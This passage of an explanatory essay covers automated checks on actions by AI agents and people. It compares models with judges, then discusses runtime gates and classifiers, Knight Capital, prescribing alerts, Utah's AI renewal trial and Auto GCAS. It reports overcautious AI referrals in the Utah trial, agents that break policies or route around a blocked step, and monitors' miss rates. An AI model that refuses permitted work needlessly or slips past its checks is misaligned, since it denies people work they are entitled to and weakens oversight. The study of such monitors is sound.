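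A language model can usually make this connection. Its training text contains many passages that link dialysis, electricity and danger, and it processes the note together with the proposed order instead of searching through consequences one at a time, as Dennett's robots do. The frame problem is therefore no longer proof that a machine couldn't connect the note with the disconnection, although the model can still miss things and nobody can prove that it has considered everything relevant.

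The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith would still not call this judgement. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes "reckoning", the calculation and pattern-finding at which computers excel, from "judgement". Someone who judges understands that the data describe a real world, cares whether they are right, and takes responsibility for acting on them. An employee with judgement knows that "flag = false" is only a database entry and that there may still be a patient.

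If this difference shows up in behaviour, it should be visible when the data don't match the world. But current models can readily write "the flag may be out of date, so someone should phone". Smith could reply that nothing is at stake for the model when it writes that. He may be right, but his objection would then be about who can take responsibility for the model's verdicts, not whether they are correct. That would be a reason not to let a machine decide, but it wouldn't show that a machine is unable to.

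### Models compared with judges

Legal experiments offer some of the best evidence on how models handle rules and circumstances, because researchers can give the same case to models and to judges. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The experiment varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges and the precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

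*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a case that judges and law students had already decided. Unlike the judges, who were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent, GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathy, much as the students had. Rewording its instructions did not make it decide like a judge.

In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters* (2022). The question was which state's law applied. Half the judges had to apply a rule that selects the law of the place of the accident. The others had to apply a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived.

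According to *AI jako soudce*, an article about the paper in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52 percent of cases. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent.

The judges' score is hard to interpret. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report on the same study, explains that the form of the law varied with its content. Some judges may simply have preferred the law of one place. The scoring also counts only one answer as right under the standard, which makes the standard work like a rule. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 follows the law very reliably, but not that it can tell when a case calls for an exception.

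Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's remark in *Judge AI* that judges' "apparent weakness" in departing from rules is "actually a strength", because it lets them avoid the bad outcomes a rule would produce.

In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, Katz and Zamir (2026, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In each short case, following the rule conflicted with doing justice. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. Asking them to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than the people.

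Newer models may balance the two better. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual decision and two faulty ones. One applied the statute whatever the circumstances, and the other relied on legal grounds that the record didn't support. On 128 of the cases, Tu and colleagues measured which of the three each model's outcome was closest to:

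| Model | Court's decision | Rigid application | Unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (a smaller, open model) | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |

When the commercial models erred, they usually chose the rigid decision. However, GPT-5.6 made only eight errors, seven of them rigid, so this is weak evidence about any one model. The cases had also been public, so the models' training data may have included some of them, although Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes.

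A more important limitation for the supplier is that each model received a prepared file with the background, the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, so someone had already decided much of what was relevant. The results show that strong models can weigh circumstances once they have them, a large improvement on older findings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), for example, models that took a Polish exam for members of an appeal board averaged 72 percent on factual correctness but less than 40 percent on legal reasoning. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and matched people's poorly.

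Together, these experiments suggest that a model is now more likely to notice the dialysis machine than to respond correctly. If the supplier told the model to apply its disconnection policy, it might mention the machine in its reasoning and still approve the order because nobody had set the flag. A model told instead to do what was fair might start forgiving debts. An explicit instruction, such as the compulsory phone call, should avoid both problems because models follow such instructions reliably, but it covers only the exceptions somebody has thought of.

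For the others, the supplier would have to test whether a model departs from a rule when it should. The test could use past accounts in which experienced staff overrode the policy and a later review agreed, mixed with accounts in which staff had no good reason to override it.

### Missing information or poor judgement?

A check can get a case wrong because it lacked a fact or because it misjudged a fact it had. More data can fix only the first kind of error. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) traced the cause of every false alarm, which provides unusually detailed evidence on the difference.

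In one scheme, a company that provides an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules, writes them as code and deposits money. If a user complains, a program checks the record of the agent's tool calls against the rules and pays the user if the agent broke one. The program applies the same kind of rule to the same kind of data as a runtime monitor, but it runs after the agent has acted, so it can't block the action.

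Across three benchmarks, the program raised a false alarm in 22 of 298 runs that contained no violation. In 15 of the 22, the user's authorisation existed only in free text. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. Her address wasn't on the program's list of permitted recipients, so the program correctly applied its rule and flagged the email. It couldn't interpret the request that authorised the email.

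The other seven came from ambiguous policies. One airline policy gave economy passengers fewer free bags than business passengers, but didn't cover the bags of someone who booked in business and then moved to economy. Hart described this kind of gap. Other cases resembled Fuller's truck. One rule, meant to stop agents stuck in a loop, told them to change strategy after more than three identical requests. The program flagged an agent that had sensibly reread a document several times while editing it. Another rule required agents to read a file before sharing it outside the company. The program flagged an agent that shared a file without reading it, although the user had named the file and asked the agent to share it.

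The label "false alarm" is open to dispute in these cases. For two of the benchmarks, a committee of three language models decided which runs broke the rules. Two people checked a sample that included two of the disputed runs and counted the repeated rereading as a real violation.

Hua and colleagues also improved the records. On customer service tasks, they added a tool that recorded the user's approval of each exact action, and the share of violations that the program detected rose from 16 to 63 percent with one model and from 19 to 58 percent with another. On office tasks, fuller records let the program apply its rules to every request. It still caught only three of eight violations, and its false alarms rose from three to five because it had more chances to apply an ambiguous rule too literally. These numbers are tiny, but they illustrate how extra data can increase the harm from a badly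 understood rule.

Catching some of the remaining violations required interpreting text, so a better record would not have been enough. In 81 of the 110 customer service runs where the program still missed a violation, catching it would have meant working out whether what the agent told the customer really came from the customer or the tools. A language model could attempt this, and could also have found the wife's address in the request. But the supplier would then be replacing missing information with uncertain judgement.

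The supplier can find out which problem it has by adding the missing fact and rerunning the check. If the verdict becomes correct, the check lacked information; otherwise, its judgement is at fault. When auto mode's classifier misread a user's consent, for instance, it already had the user's words, so a longer record of the same conversation would probably not have helped.

Sometimes the fact isn't in the record at all. Tu and colleagues built a system around the Qwen model that brought it up to the level of the commercial models. When they replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions, the system's average score fell by 24 points, more than twice the loss from removing any other component. The supplier's call note is also a written description of speech. "Caller mentioned home dialysis machine" fits either a woman whose husband uses one every night or a widow asking how to dispose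 of it. Neither a model nor an employee can determine from the note which she is, so someone has to listen to the recording or phone her.

### Should a machine decide?

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, gives a reason why a person might still have to decide even if a model could read the notes and weigh exceptions as well as the supplier's best employee. In a paper on human judgement in algorithmic decisions, first published in 2020, he discusses "individual justice", the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A statistical system works by generalising. It treats a household as it has learned to treat households with similar data, and adding more data only makes the comparison group smaller. Binns argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice, though he recognises that it is just one part of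 justice and can conflict with others, such as treating like cases alike.

One objection is that employees also generalise from the customers they have dealt with, and a language model that reads this household's notes seems closer to assessing the individual than a credit score does. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI judges would be undesirable even if they accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, because their predictions would still come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. An equally accurate system would give the household the right outcome without anyone having considered its reasons. Whether that matters probably depends on what the household wants. A family that loses its electricity may feel entitled to have had someone listen to its case, while one that keeps it has little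 reason to complain.

Anyone defending human judgement also has to account for evidence that professionals can disagree widely about identical cases. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects studies of this disagreement. Executives at an insurance company expected two of its underwriters to differ by about 10 percent when pricing the same risk, but the typical difference was 55 percent. In an older study described in the book, 208 federal judges considered the same 16 imaginary offenders and agreed unanimously on whether to impose a prison sentence in only three cases.

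Some influences on judges' decisions have nothing to do with the case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research finding that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The evidence for some such findings is weaker than for others, and other researchers have disputed a famous one about parole decisions.

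Binns's ideal calls for decisions that vary with the merits of the case, but in these studies, as in the Miami asylum rulings, decisions varied with the judge. An applicant who gets a harsh judge receives individual attention, but the outcome depends too much on who the judge is to count as individual justice.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and several models gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Compared with the judges' sentences, the models' varied less and were closer to the judges' average. The average is a convenient benchmark, but it favours any system that always gives a typical sentence, even though such a system would do badly on the unusual cases that individual justice is meant to protect.

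Consistency also requires choosing whose judgement to reproduce. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes research that makes this choice explicit, with separate models trained on individual judges' past decisions and a general model trained on cases from many judges. If the supplier trained a model on the decisions of all its staff, the model would smooth out their disagreements, including those in which one careful employee was right and the rest were wrong.

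Existing models may already favour one side. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers broadly tracked people's views of what was reasonable, but varied less and sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour companies and the government, and to match the answers of white, male, older and more educated people more closely. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive, and respondents gave only a number for each question, with almost no context. Still, a supplier that uses a model to judge between itself and a household in debt should test whether the model favours the supplier.

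The argument from accountability doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint, emphasises that a human judge can still answer for a ruling years later, while a developer may retrain or replace a model before anyone hears the appeal. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Human judges also retire, and a model's supplier remains, can keep copies of its records and often of the model, and can pay compensation.

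Explaining a decision is harder to automate. Eric Posner said in a lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But he also said that judges' published reasons can differ from their real ones, so this only partly supports leaving decisions to people. The more important difference may be that a person can be questioned, can change their mind and has something to lose by deciding badly. Posner said he wants a human to decide cases that could go either way, so that people can argue about the decision.

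His reason applies to close calls, which most of the supplier's accounts aren't. If nothing in the notes suggests a danger, a household gains little from having an employee read them instead of a model, as long as a manager is responsible for the choice of model and for its mistakes. But when it's unclear whether the patient in the note about the dialysis machine is still alive, and nobody answers the phone, someone at the supplier should decide and sign their name to the reasons, so that the household knows whom to challenge.

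## How do finance, medicine and aviation check automated actions?

Some automated actions can't wait for a person to confirm them by phone. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time it takes to dial, and a fighter jet in a dive may be seconds from the ground. Stockbrokers, hospitals and air forces therefore used automatic checks long before language models could take actions, and some of those checks have worked much better than others.

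### Limits on stock orders

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they send them. As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop:

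- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital limit
- orders with an inappropriate price or size, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

In simplified form, a check against a capital limit is a single comparison:

E + O + v ≤ L

E is the value of the positions the firm holds, O is the value of the unfilled orders it has sent, v is the value of the new order, and L is the limit. Suppose the limit is $2 million, and the firm holds positions worth $1.5 million and has $400,000 of unfilled orders. A new order for $200,000 would bring the total to $2.1 million, so the gate refuses it. A gate that ignored unfilled orders would count only $1.7 million and let the order through.

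This check limits the firm's financial exposure, but it can't determine whether a trade is sensible or whether the customer wanted it. It works the same way whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent produced the order.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the market access rule began to apply to the firm, the router malfunctioned.

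In the days before, a technician at Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, the eighth server started Power Peg.

Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted those shares and didn't retest the rest of Power Peg. So the server kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

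Knight had several controls, but none of them stopped the orders:

- A cap on prices did not apply to these 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.
- The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit.
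- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it could not stop trading.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's other controls covered orders entering the router, but Knight had no adequate control on the orders leaving it. A program that compared the two would have found 212 orders going in and millions coming out. A gate for AI agents likewise has to sit after the last component that can change or multiply an action.

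Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

Knight's compliance staff had earlier concluded that the company's controls satisfied the market access rule. According to the SEC, their assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a system used test data to generate live price quotes. Knight fixed that fault but did not look more broadly at how it prevented erroneous orders.

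Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first enforcement of the rule. It is good evidence of what can happen without a working limit, but it doesn't show how often such limits prevent losses or block legitimate trades.

### Guidance on AI agents in finance

Financial firms also want to use AI agents for work other than trading, and a limit on the value of orders may not be enough for that work. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* with a group of financial and technology companies.

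The framework in the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) white paper is based on the premise that AI agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, explains that firms therefore need real-time safeguards to keep an agent within mandates, policies and risk boundaries set in advance. The framework also covers how firms can authorise and record an agent's actions and when they should escalate them to a person, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by an employee of the database company MongoDB.

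This is similar in spirit to the market access rule, but it isn't law. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as a framework developed by the industry. MAS has separately proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, which set out expectations for boards and senior managers and for controls throughout an AI system's life. The consultation on these guidelines closed in January 2026. Fintech News Singapore reports that the final version, expected soon, will cover agents.

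A mandate is harder to enforce than a capital limit. A rule such as "pay no more than $10,000 a day to approved suppliers" is easy to check, but someone has to interpret "act in the customer's interest." The Knight case also suggests checking whether any new framework's limits can block an action, since Knight's written limits did not.

### Prescribing alerts

Many doctors prescribe through software that checks each drug against the allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function in the patient's record, and checks the dose against a permitted range. If the software finds a problem, it shows an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, usually by giving a reason such as "will monitor" or "patient has tolerated this before".

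Doctors override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. For drug interaction alerts, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90 percent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which has not yet been peer-reviewed, gives a newer estimate of 79.8 percent.

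An override may mean that a doctor ignored a real danger or that they correctly dismissed a false alarm. To distinguish these, researchers have clinicians go back through the records and judge each override. One study in the review by Poly and colleagues did this for outpatients treated between 2009 and 2011. The last column of this table is calculated from its results:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
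|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. An override rate alone therefore can't show whether the doctors or the alerts are at fault. The figures also vary greatly between hospitals. Across the review, the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from zero to 95 percent.

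Many allergy alerts are false alarms because the record is out of date or the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and also dismiss the ones that matter. The same approval fatigue affects people who supervise AI agents.

It is less clear whether the alerts protect patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight studies, covering 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without interaction checking. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14 percent lower with the alerts, but the plausible range ran from 44 percent lower to 34 percent higher, so the alerts may have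 made no difference.

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* and found more favourable results. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them, and seven of the ten that measured patients' outcomes found a benefit. The review covered other types of alert as well as interaction alerts, which may explain part of the difference. The number of favourable studies is also a poor guide to the size of the benefit. The alerts probably improve some prescriptions, but after decades of use there is still little good evidence that they make patients healthier.

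Common remedies include ranking alerts by severity and checking the patient's test results before showing an alert. Some hospitals also use "hard stops", which prevent the doctor from simply dismissing the alert. A hard stop makes sense for an alert that is nearly always right, but using one for every allergy alert in the study above would obstruct many safe prescriptions.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

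In Utah, an AI system now proposes prescription renewals and a doctor checks them. In January 2026, the state agreed to a 12-month trial of the system, built by the company Doctronic, for patients with chronic conditions. The system asks the patient questions, looks at their prescription history and checks for drug interactions. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

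The system can't start a new prescription or change a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out controlled and addictive substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also lists pain management drugs, ADHD medicines and injectables as excluded. That leaves about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

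The trial has three phases. In the first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that this phase covers the first 250 patients, that doctors review decisions for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and that reviews are monthly from then on. But according to Becker's Hospital Review, the first phase covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, which could be many more. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on only 10 percent of cases. After seven months, the trial was still in its first phase.

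Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. The system passed the remaining 28 percent of requests to a doctor, who judged 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious.

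The 91 percent agreement makes the system look better than its miss rate does. Out of 1,000 requests, it would recommend 720 renewals, and the first doctor would question about 65 of them. It would refer the other 280, about 193 of them with good reason. If the first doctor was always right, about 258 requests needed a closer look and the system missed 65 of them, or a quarter. If the second doctor's approval is taken as final, the miss rate is closer to a tenth. These figures are rough, and a request that needs another blood test isn't necessarily dangerous.

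Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, although the state has begun an independent review. They relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not learn of it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the trial should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider, which might reveal some of what the AI had missed.

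The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that the state had told it about the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the trial. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the board's argument that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The state replied that a doctor was still reviewing every recommendation.

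About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses to deliberate deception, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have strong evidence that the system benefited patients.

The trial has so far tested an AI that assists doctors, so its safety record can't show what will happen when renewals go straight to the pharmacy. The AI's overcautious referrals will also create pressure to relax it. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would help patients waiting for medicine they need, but it could increase misses. The state's office says it isn't in a hurry to reduce the overcaution.

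### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In aviation, engineers have developed a way to supervise a system that is too complicated to verify. The method, called run-time assurance, combines three components:

- a complex controller that normally operates the aircraft
- a simple backup that can carry out one safe manoeuvre
- a monitor that switches to the backup just before it would be too late for the backup to work

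The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". If engineers verify the monitor and the backup, the complex controller can have mistakes without making the aircraft unsafe, at least for the danger the monitor covers.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way, although the "complex controller" it supervises is usually a human pilot. It protects pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes often happen because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high acceleration. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to them.

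Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control as long as

h(t) − g(t) > b for every moment t of the recovery

Here h(t) is the predicted height of the aircraft, g(t) is the height of the ground beneath it, and b is a safety margin. When the condition is about to fail, the system takes over and pulls up.

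Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 250 metres per second. If it takes one second to begin its recovery, it loses 125 metres of height before the pull-up starts. It loses about another 215 metres during a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system therefore has to act at about 340 metres plus the margin. Acting at 1,000 metres would be safer in one sense, but it would interrupt pilots who were diving on purpose.

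These interruptions, called nuisance activations, are false alarms. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, the designers gave avoiding them a higher priority than saving the aircraft. An interruption during a low-level attack could endanger the pilot, and a pilot who no longer trusts the system may override it or switch it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's US fighter units, likewise lists acting only when necessary ahead of preventing collisions.

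The developers used a related system, which lets pilots trigger the recovery themselves, to work out what counts as a nuisance activation. Test crews at Edwards Air Force Base then adjusted the path predictions, the recovery manoeuvre and the height margins to protect against more crashes and reduce nuisance activations.

The older version only warned the pilot, so it couldn't help one who was unconscious. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that it usually worked but often warned late, and that it gave false instructions to pull up.

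The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. Both organisations helped develop the system. Some of those pilots might have recovered without it, but probably not many, because it waits until almost the last possible moment to act. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but the count of saves can't confirm that.

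### Which AI actions could have such a check?

Auto GCAS has a boundary that instruments can measure, a fallback that engineers know to be safe, and few false alarms. A capital limit has the first two, since software can add up a firm's orders and refuse the next one. Refusing an order leaves the firm holding what it has already bought, which may still lose value, but it stops the firm from adding to that exposure.

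Prescribing alerts fail mainly because of false alarms. A program can measure a dose, but the record often lacks the facts that determine whether that dose is dangerous for a particular patient. Withholding a prescription isn't always safe, because a patient who doesn't get a renewal may run out of a medicine they need.

Actions by AI agents differ in the same respects:

| Proposed action | Can software measure the boundary? | Is there a safe fallback? |
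|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Mostly, from the amount, the payee and the running total | Usually, by holding the payment |
| Delete a database | Partly, by checking which data would go and whether a backup exists | Yes, by leaving the data alone |
| Renew a prescription | Partly, from doses and known interactions | Not always |
| Publish a statement about someone | Hardly, because the harm depends on its meaning and truth | Usually, by waiting |
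| Disconnect a household | Only the notices, dates and medical flag | Yes for the household, by leaving the power on |

Stopping an agent halfway can also be dangerous. If it is moving customer records between systems, an interruption could leave some records in neither. Its developers would need to build and test a way to finish or undo the move before the agent starts, because people under pressure may choose badly, as Knight's staff did when they removed the working code.

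Auto GCAS's low rate of false alarms may be the hardest feature to copy. A diving pilot's intentions are unclear at 1,000 metres, but a pilot who has not begun to pull up by the last safe moment almost certainly needs help. Auto GCAS can wait for that moment because the danger develops gradually. Most harmful tool calls give no such warning. A command to delete a database looks the same whether or not the user wants it, and waiting longer would not help a checker tell the difference.

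The electricity supplier can always fall back on leaving the power on for another day, which is safe for the household, but it has no instrument that detects a dialysis patient. The gate could block any disconnection without a record of a conversation with someone at the address in the past week, but it could check only that the conversation took place.

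## What do the checks cost, and which actions should wait for which?

Speaking to someone at the address before each disconnection might take the supplier's staff ten minutes. Few people would object to that before cutting off someone's power, but the agent also makes hundreds of small account changes that don't justify ten minutes each. A simple calculation helps identify which checks are worth the time.

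### When a check pays

On average, a check is worth running when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

- p is the chance that the action is harmful
- d is the detection rate, or one minus the miss rate
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- c is the cost of running the check once
- f is the false-alarm rate
- B is the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the average cost of having it. This rule helps decide whether to run a check at all, whereas the earlier JevAct threshold applies once a model has estimated a probability.

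Suppose an employee who costs $30 an hour checks two kinds of action. All the figures here are invented:

| | Change email preferences | Disconnect a household |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss (L) | $5 | $5 million |
| Cost of the check (c) | $1 | $5 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of a wrong block (B) | $1 | $20 |
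| **Loss prevented per check** | **$0.04** | **$400** |
| **Cost per check** | **$1.10** | **$7** |

The $5 million is the value assigned to a death, and is in the range that governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. A mistake with email preferences is a hundred times as likely as a fatal disconnection, but staff can correct it in minutes. The phone call would still be worth its cost if only one disconnection in 570,000 were fatal.

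L has to include the household's loss. If the supplier counted only the compensation it expected to pay, say $50,000, the loss prevented would fall to $4 and the phone call would seem too expensive.

The rule also can't show that the action is worth taking. The call misses 20 percent of the fatal cases, which leaves an expected loss of $100 per disconnection. If the household owes $80, the supplier would do better to leave the power on.

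A rule written as code typically takes milliseconds or less to run, while people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took 16 to 39 seconds per decision. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found no overhead figures for five of them. None of the studies they reviewed measured how much longer a whole task takes with checks in place.

A very fast check can still be worthless. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a rule-based monitor that withheld suspicious answers from agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per run and reduced the share of wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same number of answers at random would have.

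In the rule, d equals f for such a monitor. If its running cost is negligible, the condition becomes p × L > (1 − p) × B, which does not depend on the monitor. This holds when the agent's actions do more harm than good on average, in which case the sensible response is to stop the agent. Anyone testing a check should therefore compare it with random blocking as well as with no check.

### What rarity does

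The table applies the published error rates of auto mode's classifier, a 17 percent miss rate and a 0.4 percent false-alarm rate, to 10,000 actions, and shows what happens as harmful ones become rarer:

| Harmful actions | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |

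With 10 harmful actions, about one block in six is correct. The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows, so the share of correct blocks can't by itself show whether a gate is good. The miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the number of harmful actions caught is uncertain.

How much 40 wrong blocks matter depends on how each block is handled. Anthropic says that in auto mode, a wrong block leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. If each block went to a person instead, 40 of the 48 requests they read would be harmless, which could lead to approval fatigue.

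On the same figures, auto mode's fast filter, used alone, would catch about one more of the 10 harmful actions but block about 810 more harmless ones. Leaving running costs aside, that is worthwhile only if a missed action does nearly 800 times as much harm as a wrong block. This may well be true of deleting a live database, so a company could reasonably use the fast filter alone for a few kinds of action and the full classifier for the rest.

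### The verifier tax

Blocking an action may also leave the task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. The paper tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with and without a gate. In the gated version, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and checked it against the company's policy. If the model rejected the action, it could try again up to three times.

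With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the gate intercepted 94.1 percent of actions that broke the policy. But the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed both correctly and without a violation, stayed below 5 percent in every gated setting:

| Model and tasks | Safe success, no gate | Safe success, gate | All successes, no gate | All successes, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
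| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

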